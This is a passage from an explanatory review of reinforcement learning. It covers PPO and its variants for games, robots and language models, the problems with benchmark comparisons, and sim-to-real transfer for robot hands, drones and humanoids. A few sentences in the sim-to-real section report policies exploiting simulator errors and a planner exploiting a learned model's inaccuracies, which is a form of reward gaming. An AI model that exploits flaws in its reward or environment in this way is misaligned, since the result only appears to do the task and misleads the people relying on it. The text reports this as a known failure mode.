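Greater capability can improve robustness. Deeper networks did much better on new CoinRun levels, and larger ones did better on Procgen. But those tests draw new levels at random, while an attacker looks for the cases that the agent handles worst. An agent can therefore improve a lot on typical cases and still lose to an attacker.

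### How well the remedies work

Of the measured remedies for memorisation, more varied training has the largest effect. Increasing the number of CoinRun training levels from 500 to 4,000 raised the IMPALA network's success rate on new levels from 80 to 96 percent, with no additional steps of experience. Varied training conditions are easy to produce for a game that generates its own levels, but much harder to produce for a robot or a live service.

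Cobbe and colleagues also tested ways to improve agents trained on only 500 CoinRun levels. One was data augmentation, in which they covered random parts of each image with coloured rectangles so that the network could not depend on any one detail. This is similar to domain randomisation, which roboticists use to move policies from simulators to real machines. Data augmentation, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network) and a penalty on large weights each improved performance on new levels. Combining the three was only slightly better than using the best one alone, so they probably address much the same problem.

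Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour improved robustness even more. The researchers either replaced some of its actions with random ones or rewarded it for having a less predictable policy. Both methods reduced sample efficiency: the agent learned more slowly, so the researchers doubled the training to 512 million steps. The gain in robustness may not carry over to every game, since randomly repeating actions often failed to prevent memorisation in earlier work on mazes.

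Larger networks can improve both robustness and sample efficiency. In the Procgen experiments, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of the IMPALA network, and the wider versions learned faster and did better on new levels. The wider BBF network did worse on Atari 100k, but the Procgen agents had 200 million steps of varied experience. Cobbe and colleagues also lowered the learning rate as the network grew, which the BBF researchers did not do.

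None of these remedies is a general solution. Augmentation can reduce reliance on colour, but it does not teach the agent to seek the coin rather than the end of the level. Adversarial training prepares an agent for the attacks it was trained on, but an attacker can look for others.

The game-playing agents in these tests all started with random weights, so their failures are weak evidence about agents that start with a pretrained model. Pretraining could help by giving the agent a better idea of what matters in a new situation, or by letting it learn faster there. Onoda and colleagues' experiment with a small world model supports only the second possibility.

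Some language-model agents in *Learn2Play Bench* also depended on superficial details, but those results do not show whether reinforcement learning caused or reduced the problem. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same harness, on environments and tools that were not part of the training.

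## Why PPO and its variants are still in use

Many of the fragile agents in these tests were trained with PPO, including those that memorised CoinRun levels and those that lost at Pong when the opponent stood still. OpenAI researchers introduced the algorithm in 2017, and variants of it now train language models. Its continued use would be worrying if better algorithms existed and researchers could not tell they were better, and there is some evidence that this is the case.

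### From the policy gradient to PPO

The policy gradient weights each action by its advantage, which is the return minus the critic's estimate. In practice, PPO blends actual rewards with the critic's estimates for later states to make the advantage less noisy.

After one update on a batch of experience, the policy has changed and the batch comes from an old version of it. To use the batch again, the algorithm weights each action by a probability ratio:

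$$\rho(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the old policy moved the paddle up with probability 0.2 and the new one does so with probability 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. The weighting works because the old policy's probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\rho(\theta)\,A(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, and the algorithm can therefore estimate it from old data. Before the first update, every ratio is 1, so the gradient of ρA is the ordinary policy gradient.

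The ratio corrects for how often the new policy would choose each action, but not for the different situations it would then reach, so the estimate is reliable only while the two policies are similar. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, keeps them similar by limiting their KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This requires a fairly complicated calculation at every update.

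Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with a simpler objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and four cases show the effect:

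| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Effect of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Makes the action less likely |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Makes the action more likely |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

In the first row, the action was good and is already 1.5 times as likely as before. Raising its probability further would leave the objective at 2.4, so the gradient is zero. In the second row, a bad action has become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of other updates. The gradient is not zero, so training can correct this.

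Clipping removes the incentive for large policy changes but does not prevent them. The first update on a new batch is the same with or without clipping, because every ratio of new to old action probabilities starts at 1. The size of that update depends on the learning rate. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the largest ratios in PPO's training consistently exceeded the clipping limit, although the average change in the policy stayed small.

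### Why PPO discards its experience

In the original experiments on simulated robots, PPO collected 2,048 steps and went through them ten times in groups of 64, making 320 small updates. On Atari, it collected 128 steps from each of eight copies of the game and went through them three times. In both cases, it then discarded the batch and collected a new one.

Each further pass over the same batch helps less. As the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, more samples reach the clipping limit and stop contributing to the gradient. The advantages are also estimates for the old policy, and the batch lacks situations that only the new policy would reach.

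Making repeated passes over each batch of data made PPO more sample-efficient than simpler policy-gradient methods. Schulman and colleagues compared it with ACER, an off-policy method, on 49 Atari games. PPO had the higher average score over the whole of training on 30 games and ACER on 18, but over the last 100 episodes ACER was ahead on 28 games and PPO on 19. PPO was thus not clearly the better performer even in 2017, but its developers emphasised that it was much simpler. OpenAI announced that it had made PPO its default because it was easy to use and performed well.

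### Random seeds, network sizes and software

Comparisons like these are less reliable than they look. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

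The choice of implementation mattered even more. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings. After two million steps, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who compared a new algorithm with the third implementation could report a large improvement that would disappear in a comparison with the first.

PPO was also sensitive to the size of its policy network. With two layers of 64 units, it scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah and 2,790 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With layers of 400 and 300 units and all other settings unchanged, it scored −1,180 and 61. The larger network's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much, measured by KL divergence, so it probably needed a lower learning rate or tighter clipping. Settings that work for one network can therefore fail completely for another, although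 this result doesn't rule out using PPO with larger networks.

### What explains PPO's lead over TRPO

Engstrom and colleagues asked whether clipping was really the reason PPO outperformed TRPO. The standard PPO software contained nine further techniques that the original paper barely mentioned or left out. They included rescaling rewards and observations, choosing the initial weights in a particular way and gradually lowering the learning rate. None of these depends on clipping, so the researchers could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average score:

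| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra techniques | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with them but without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The usual comparison is between the first and fourth rows, where PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the extra techniques, PPO is 56 points behind on Walker2d and leads by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. Most of its advantage therefore came from the extra techniques.

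When both algorithms use these techniques, TRPO scores much higher than PPO on Humanoid but lower on Walker2d. The Humanoid comparison somewhat favors TRPO, because TRPO used the best combination of techniques found in a search, while PPO used the standard set.

PPO without clipping did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid and slightly worse on Hopper, but 13 percent worse on Walker2d. Schulman and colleagues had found a much larger effect of clipping. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best result scores 1, their agents averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without it. The negative average was mainly due to a very bad result on HalfCheetah.

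The learning rates probably explain much of the difference. Schulman and colleagues kept the same rate when they removed clipping, whereas Engstrom and colleagues searched for a new one, and the best rates without clipping were five to seven and a half times lower. Small steps can apparently provide much of the benefit of clipping. Clipping is still useful if it lets people use larger steps with a less careful search for the learning rate.

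### A test with 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran a much broader test in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, putting more than 50 design choices into one program and training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Since some choices work only in combination, they varied related ones together at random. They compared options by the 95th percentile of their scores, roughly what a researcher would get by trying 20 combinations and keeping the best.

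PPO's objective did better than five alternatives on four of the robots and was among the best on the fifth. Even when each alternative used its best settings, PPO still led on the two hardest robots, Ant and Humanoid. The ordinary policy gradient was one of the two worst objectives on every robot, probably because it has no protection against outdated data.

Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that keeping the new policy close to the old one is crucial for learning from little experience. This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that PPO can work without clipping, because a low learning rate also keeps the policies close. The two studies also measured performance differently. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each algorithm for its average reward, while Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged performance over the whole run, which favours agents that learn quickly.

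Some choices that papers rarely mention had large effects. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66 percent, because the agent's first actions then hardly depended on its observations. Rescaling the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly reduced performance on Walker2d. Clipping changes in the critic's estimates, a technique from the standard PPO software, made results worse at every setting.

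Both studies used robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with networks that receive joint positions directly. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) warns that such conclusions may not apply to Atari. They are even less certain to apply to language models, which start from pretrained weights and choose among many thousands of tokens.

### How GRPO replaces the critic

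When PPO trains a language model, each token is an action and the critic estimates the final score after every token. The critic is often as large as the model itself, so it takes up a lot of memory. Accurate estimates are also hard to learn if the only reward is a check of the final answer, thousands of tokens later.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and each attempt's advantage depends on how its reward R compares with those of the group:

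$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are correct. If correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so GRPO gives more weight to rare successes.

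If all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. On hard problems, all eight are often wrong. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts 92 percent of the time.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it also reinforces mistakes in the reasoning if the final answer is correct. It keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, applied to each token, and adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

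DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sets separate upper and lower clipping limits and gives long answers more weight. If all attempts at a prompt get the same score, it samples other prompts to find ones with mixed results.

### Comparisons on language models

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained language models on the Countdown Game, a number puzzle, and tested them on general reasoning benchmarks. Models trained with each of the three algorithms outperformed their base models. Larger groups made GRPO and DAPO more stable and more accurate. DAPO gave the best overall results, but only with its extra sampling switched off, so one of its main additions did not help on this task.

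Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SPPO* that PPO's critic performs poorly on long answers because its estimates distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones only near the end, giving little useful information about the earlier reasoning. Their alternative, sequence-level PPO, keeps a critic but uses it to make only one estimate per prompt, the probability that the model will solve it. If that probability is 0.25, every token of a correct answer receives an advantage of +0.75 and every token of an incorrect one −0.25. The method needs only one attempt per prompt, compared with eight for GRPO in their tests.

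They also included two simpler estimators. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others, so in the example with two correct attempts out of eight, the advantages would be +0.86 and −0.29. ReMax compares an attempt with the score of the answer the model produces when it always picks the most likely token. The scores are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

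| Method | What it compares the reward with | PPO's clipping | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO | Critic's estimate at each token | Yes | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| ReMax | Score of the most likely answer | Not in its original form | 46.7 | 57.1 |
| RLOO | Average of the other attempts | Not in its original form | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| GRPO | Average of the group | Yes | 47.1 | 57.4 |
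| Sequence-level PPO | Critic's estimate for the prompt | Yes | 48.1 | 58.1 |

PPO made the smaller model slightly worse but improved the larger one by four points, so it does not always fail at this kind of task. The other methods are within about two points of each other. Two of the five benchmarks are annual competitions with 30 problems each. Consistently solving one more of these problems would raise the average by 0.67 points, which is more than the gap between GRPO and RLOO on the larger model.

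The difference in training time is larger. Wang and colleagues report that sequence-level PPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast, mainly because it did not have to generate eight answers per prompt. They developed the method themselves, so the result needs independent confirmation.

These methods differ mostly in how they estimate the advantage. All of them still learn from the model's recent attempts, and GRPO, DAPO and sequence-level PPO also keep the clipped ratio. Language-model training therefore still relies on PPO's update, but not always on the whole algorithm, since GRPO and DAPO have dropped the critic.

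### Why researchers keep choosing PPO

PPO is popular for games and simulated robots because simulators produce experience so quickly that wasting some hardly matters. PufferLib, a software project, reports up to four million training steps a second on one graphics card. This reason doesn't apply to language models, where generating the attempts takes a large part of the computation. On-policy training has a different advantage there, because small changes in the probability of each token multiply over a long answer, and old attempts soon no longer represent what the current model would write.

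PPO also suits large parallel systems. Thousands of copies of a simulator can run the same policy at once, and their combined data is used to update it before the next round. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that using more copies shortened training but sharply reduced performance on some robots when the total number of steps stayed the same. A researcher with a fast simulator may still prefer the shorter training time.

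Others attribute PPO's success to its tolerance of poor tuning, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the original tests, clipping limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all scored well, between 0.70 and 0.82. But the failures with larger networks show that other settings matter a great deal.

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bouftini and Benzaouia (2026) describe PPO as extremely sensitive to its settings, because several of them jointly determine how far each update moves the policy. They added a rule that stops the updates on a batch once the policy has moved far enough. With this change, PPO outperformed earlier policy-gradient methods on a set of simulated control tasks. They conclude that many reported improvements over PPO came from comparisons with a badly tuned version.

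If this is right, PPO is better than many published comparisons suggest, but it is not especially tolerant of poor tuning. People may find it reliable because years of use have produced working settings that newcomers can copy.

### Vinitsky's argument about benchmarks

In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Eugene Vinitsky (2026) argues instead that better algorithms probably exist but researchers have no agreed way to identify them. Most people want to know whether an algorithm will work on their own problem, and a better score on a standard benchmark such as Atari is only weak evidence that it will.

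Readers of a new paper therefore take its main idea and ignore its results. PPO, by contrast, has worked in games, robotics and language models, so people expect it to work again. Vinitsky notes that a few newer techniques, including GRPO and tree search, have also become standard, and that each was associated with a major success. He suspects that some would make results worse on other problems.

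The studies of seeds and software, along with Castro's finding that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow is unstable, support Vinitsky's view that published scores are hard to interpret. But Vinitsky infers researchers' motives from his knowledge of the field, not from a survey. His argument also cannot show that better general-purpose algorithms exist, because the evidence is too weak to tell whether they do.

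He proposes testing algorithms on a great many benchmarks and adopting changes that improve the overall ranking. Fast simulators make this more practical, but he acknowledges that they favour algorithms like PPO. When each step takes almost no time, an algorithm that does more computation to use fewer steps looks slow. Even a large set of benchmarks might have little in common with the problems people want to solve.

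### Faster methods for humanoid robots

Simulated humanoids are a good test of these explanations because parallel simulation supplies plenty of data, which should favour PPO. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) adapted TD3, the older off-policy algorithm that Tessler had found competitive after tuning. They ran many simulators in parallel, used 32,768 stored steps in each update and trained the critic to predict a range of possible returns instead of a single average.

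FastTD3 solved a range of tasks in under three hours on one graphics card, in a benchmark where earlier algorithms had failed at many tasks after 48 hours. It also took less time than PPO to learn to walk, particularly on rough ground with randomly varied physical conditions. A FastTD3 policy also transferred to a full-size humanoid robot, although it controlled only 12 joints and the arms were fixed.

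Later work extended the approach. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) applies FastTD3 and a similar version of SAC to humanoids with all their joints active. In some of the training, the simulator pushes the robot every one to three seconds. *FlashSAC* (2026) compares its algorithm, trained for 50 million steps, with a highly optimised version of PPO trained for 200 million steps with about three times as much computation. FlashSAC still reached higher final performance on walking humanoids and robot hands, but only slightly higher performance on simpler robots.

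These results weaken two of the explanations. Off-policy methods can also use thousands of parallel simulators, and PPO's wasted experience becomes a disadvantage if another method gets better results in less time. PPO remains competitive on simple robots, where collecting more experience makes up for using it inefficiently. However, the new methods' developers ran all these comparisons, and Bouftini and Benzaouia's findings are a reason to want independent comparisons.

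Seo and colleagues also found a practical obstacle to replacing PPO. With a reward that produced a natural walk under PPO, FastTD3 learned abrupt arm movements that made the policy unsuitable for a real robot. With stronger penalties, FastTD3 learned a smooth walk, but PPO trained slowly and produced a policy that walked too slowly. Existing rewards may suit PPO partly because engineers adjusted them until PPO worked well, which would put any new algorithm at a disadvantage.

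Vinitsky's argument is weaker for humanoid walking than for most problems, because the benchmark closely resembles the task and an engineer can try a new algorithm in a few hours. If his explanation is correct, off-policy methods should replace PPO sooner for humanoid walking than elsewhere. If they do not, habit and rewards designed for PPO would be more likely reasons for its continued use.

### An update rule discovered by machine

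In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh and colleagues had a computer discover the update rule. Many agents learned across a large set of environments, and a second learning process used their combined experience to improve the rule that trained them. The resulting rule outperformed existing rules on Atari, and it beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used in its discovery.

The results on new benchmarks partly answer Vinitsky's objection, because they show that an improvement can transfer beyond the tasks that produced it. However, they are still benchmark results, so they do not show whether the rule would beat PPO at training a robot or a language model. The rule is also a neural network, which would be much harder to diagnose than PPO's clipped ratio when a training run fails.

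## Training in simulators and transferring to real machines

FastTD3 and PPO can train a humanoid robot to walk within hours because they train it in a simulator. The policy then has to run on a real machine, whose motors, sensors and surroundings never quite match the simulated ones. The resulting loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a simulator has a 1 percent chance of departing from reality at each step, for instance by letting a foot grip where the real foot would slip. The chance that a 100-step run never departs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so about 63 percent of runs depart by the end. If the chance at each step is at most 1 percent, then 63 percent is an upper limit.

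The simulation lemma converts such errors into a bound on the return. It compares the value V of one policy in the real environment and in the simulator:

$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,V_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

In this version, from *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), ε_R is the largest error in the simulated reward. ε_P is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all states, and V_max is the largest possible return. Since V_max is proportional to the horizon 1/(1 − γ), the effect of errors in the dynamics grows with the square of the horizon. The effect of errors in the reward grows only in proportion to the horizon, so they are less serious, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

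With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest return is 100. A reward error of 0.01 at every step changes the return by at most 1. If the simulator assigns 1 percent of the transition probability to the wrong states, ε_P is 0.02, because it counts that probability both where it is missing and where it reappears. The bound on the change in return is then 99, almost the whole range. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) lowers this bound to about 50 by tracking how much the real and simulated distributions of states still overlap. Even with the lower bound, a policy that scores 90 in the simulator might score only about 40 in reality.

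A real machine usually differs from its simulator a little at every step, rather than occasionally jumping to a different state. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for this case, but it holds only if the system barely magnifies small differences. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, even a system that just preserves a difference in position meets this condition only if its policy hardly reacts to that difference. The condition is too pessimistic for many machines, because a good policy reacts in a way that shrinks the error, as when a robot that leans too far left steps to the left.

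Training increases the effect of simulator errors, because it favours whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of an error. For example, the physics engine MuJoCo lets solid objects overlap slightly, and a policy could learn a grip that depends on the overlap. In *How to train your robot with deep reinforcement learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) report this problem from their own work at Google, where a planner exploited inaccuracies in a learned model and performed inconsistently. A more accurate simulator reduces the problem, but the policy may still exploit the errors that remain.

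### Measuring the real machine

The most direct remedy for a mismatch between simulator and machine is to measure the machine and adjust the simulator. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) did this for a five-fingered hand at OpenAI in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, and the joints moved visibly differently. They added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger except the thumb, and tuned the simulator until its joint positions matched the recorded ones as closely as possible. This improved performance significantly.

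Calibration takes specialist work and may not last. The researchers also retested a policy from an earlier project. In that project, the policy had rotated a block to an average of 18.8 target positions in a row before failing. On the newer set-up it averaged only 4.0, presumably because the hand and its simulation had changed.

An engineer can also adjust the machine to match the simulator. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adds a control layer that makes each real motor respond like the simulated one. Policies then worked on a robot arm, a robot with wheeled legs and a walking humanoid without further training, which is known as zero-shot transfer. The method corrects for differences between real and simulated joints, but not for differences in the objects a robot handles, such as how slippery a cup is.

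### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation trains the policy in many slightly different simulators in the hope that reality falls within their range. If λ lists the friction, masses, delays and other properties of one simulated world, and P is the distribution from which the software draws them, training looks for the weights θ that do best on average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\big[J(\theta;\lambda)\big]$$

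This changes the objective, which is needed when the optimum is fragile, as in Doyle's example. The ranges are hard to choose because a policy trained on ranges that are too narrow fails on the real machine, while ranges that are too wide may prevent it from learning the task.

Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of how widely to vary the simulator's properties. Training starts in a single calibrated simulator. From time to time, the software picks one property, such as friction, sets it to the edge of its current range and draws the others at random. It widens the range if the policy does well there and narrows it if the policy does badly. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the cube's mass varied more than fourfold.

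They compared this with ranges set by hand, using the block task. A perfect run reaches 50 targets, and each score on the real hand is an average over ten trials:

| Choice of ranges | Training time | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, larger and longer run | not given | 46.7 | 32.0 |

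The two policies trained for the same amount of time did about equally well in simulation, but one did five times as well as the other on the real hand. Simulation scores are therefore a poor guide to which policy will transfer.

Randomisation had an even greater effect on vision. A network trained on simulated images without it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on the real hand, which is about as bad as random guessing. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on the real hand.

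The main drawback is that the policy needs more experience, because it has to learn to handle many versions of the task. When Akkaya and colleagues kept the ranges fixed, training took longer with wider ranges.

### Teachers with extra information

A policy that has to act the same way on ice and on concrete will be too cautious on concrete or too bold on ice. It would do better if it received the surface type as an input. A simulator can provide that information, but the real robot has no sensor for it.

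A common solution for legged robots, described in a Stanford lecture (2026), has two stages. First, PPO trains a teacher policy that receives nearly everything in the simulator, including the terrain, the contact forces and any pushes. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only what the real robot can sense, such as its recent joint angles and accelerations. The student can learn, for example, to treat the ground as slippery when a foot has just moved further than the command should have moved it. In a variant called Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), the student reproduces the teacher's internal summary of the conditions instead of its actions.

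A one-stage alternative gives the extra information only to the critic, which the robot doesn't need after training. Akkaya and colleagues did this with the hand, and their policy had a memory, so it could infer hidden conditions. In 10,000 simulated trials, it took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds for later ones. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it temporarily slowed down again. A separate network predicted from the memory's contents whether the cube was larger than average, with over 80 percent accuracy. For mass, the accuracy was only 50 to 60 percent, possibly because mass matters less for the task.

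The two-stage method requires a second round of training, and the student can infer only conditions that have already affected its sensors. For example, a robot can't detect ice from its joint angles before stepping on it.

### Corrections learned from real data

Some effects, such as the turbulent air around a drone, are hard to measure or write as equations. Engineers can record how the real machine behaves, compare the recordings with the simulator's predictions, and train a model to predict the difference. They then add this correction to the simulator and continue training the policy there.

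*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a racing drone called Swift. A policy trained in simulation first flew the real track while motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's exact position. The researchers used these flights to learn one correction for the drone's motion and another for its estimates of its own position. The motion errors were mostly repeatable, but the position errors looked random, so the researchers modelled the position errors as a probability distribution.

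This takes little real data, but the first policy must fly well enough to collect it, and the corrections depend on the track, the drone and its sensors. Correcting a simulator image by image is also difficult, so *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* corrects a world model's compressed description of the scene. The method worked on a physical lane-following robot.

### Results from 2019 to 2023

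The best-known early success is OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's cube. Conventional software worked out the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. The policy trained with PPO on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, using 64 graphics cards and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. That experience accumulated over several months while the researchers kept changing the simulator and the network, so training the final version from scratch might have needed less.

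Akkaya and colleagues tested the best policy ten times on a sequence of 43 face rotations and cube flips, which is as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. It completed at least half of the sequence in six trials and all of it in two. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the policy relied on cameras alone, it completed half the sequence in two trials and never finished it. With only ten trials, the true rate of finishing the sequence with the sensor-equipped cube could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

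The policy still managed several rotations when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, but they did not measure how often it succeeded.

Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a track with seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races, including most of those against each pilot, and its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower.

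The conditions were not quite equal. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and could sense its own acceleration. The pilots had cameras that refreshed four times as fast. The pilots were also far more robust, because they could carry on after a crash or when the lighting changed. Swift's training did not include recovery from crashes, and its vision system relied on the track looking the same as before. Swift did not perceive its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

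In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in a simulator to control all the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped nuclear fusion vessel that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The policy then controlled the real machine. According to the review *Plasma Control*, it produced both conventional and complex plasma shapes, and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. These experiments demonstrate the controller's range, so they are hard to compare with repeated attempts at one task.

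A policy trained in simulation has steered stratospheric balloons through winds that nobody can simulate exactly. These balloons have no engine and steer by rising or sinking into winds that blow in a useful direction. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained the policy on past wind data with added random variation, because wind records and forecasts are incomplete. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, the policy kept balloons near their stations better than the operator's previous algorithm.

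### Humanoids and manipulation in 2025 and 2026

Zero-shot transfer is now common for walking and whole-body movement. *Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that returned shuttlecocks with lunging forehand and twisting backhand strokes without training on the real robot. Its movements still differed noticeably from those in simulation.

*HuGo* (2026) reports success rates for humanoid robots that move objects while walking. A language model writes the program that directs the robot, and an existing controller handles balance and movement. The best program succeeded in 14 of 15 real trials on one task and 10 of 15 on another, close to its results in simulation. Other programs with high success rates in simulation transferred less well, much as happened with OpenAI's hand. The robot also relied on a motion-capture system to observe its surroundings,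 which it would not have in a home.

Paxton (2026) writes in *Ep#101* of the RoboPapers podcast that reinforcement learning has greatly improved the control of humanoid bodies but has yet to produce strong results in manipulation, because manipulation tasks are difficult to simulate accurately. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg similarly says that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person but are not close to human dexterity. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, found real gains in reinforcement learning but judged general-purpose robots to be a long way off.

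Some simple manipulation skills do transfer to real robots. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* reports that MolmoBot picks up objects and opens drawers and doors on real robots without training on any real data. It learned from more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and 130,000 objects, and its developers attribute the result to this variety. That agrees with the CoinRun and robot hand experiments, but it is evidence about simulated data in general, not specifically about reinforcement learning.

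Other groups add a little real data. *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025) trains a world model by imitation in a simulator and then adjusts it using recorded data. Success rates on real robots were at least 23.3 percent higher than those of methods that learned by imitation from fixed data alone.

### Why some tasks transfer better

Walking suits simulation because it depends mostly on the robot itself, whose parts are rigid and whose dimensions the manufacturer knows. Designers can account for varied ground by randomising a few properties, such as slope and friction. Small errors rarely ruin a run, since the robot can correct its balance at the next step and each foot doesn't have to land in an exact spot. Drone flight suits simulation for similar reasons, and it also involves no contact with other objects.

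When a robot hand grips an object, an error of a millimetre or a slight difference in friction can make a finger slip. The hand may then drop the object, with no chance to correct the mistake. Objects also differ far more than floors do, and engineers rarely have measurements for them.

Even one familiar object can be hard to model. Akkaya and colleagues built their simulated Rubik's cube from 26 pieces with 66 possible movements, and it jammed too easily until they rounded the edges of the pieces. They considered it impossible to simulate the real cube accurately and relied on randomisation instead.

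Cloth is even harder to simulate because it has no fixed shape and touches itself when it folds. Ibarz and colleagues describe an early method that needed no equations for cloth, in which a robot learned to predict video from its own recorded experience and used the predictions to fold shorts and cover objects with a towel.

Simulating crowds presents another difficulty. In *World Models*, Pim De Witte gives the example of a football crowd, for which a conventional program would have to specify the behaviour of thousands of people, any of whom might bring a home-made flag. His company, General Intuition, develops learned alternatives, so he has an interest in the argument. But people in a crowd also react to a robot, and no physical law describes how, which supports his point.

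A more detailed simulator does not always help. In argmin's *Reticulating Splines*, Recht writes that no one knows how accurate a simulator has to be. He cites work on autonomous driving in which a crude model of the car's motion did as well as a more accurate one. A car with good brakes and steering can correct many modelling errors as it drives, but a robot hand often has only one chance to catch a falling object.

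### Conventional simulations of real scenes

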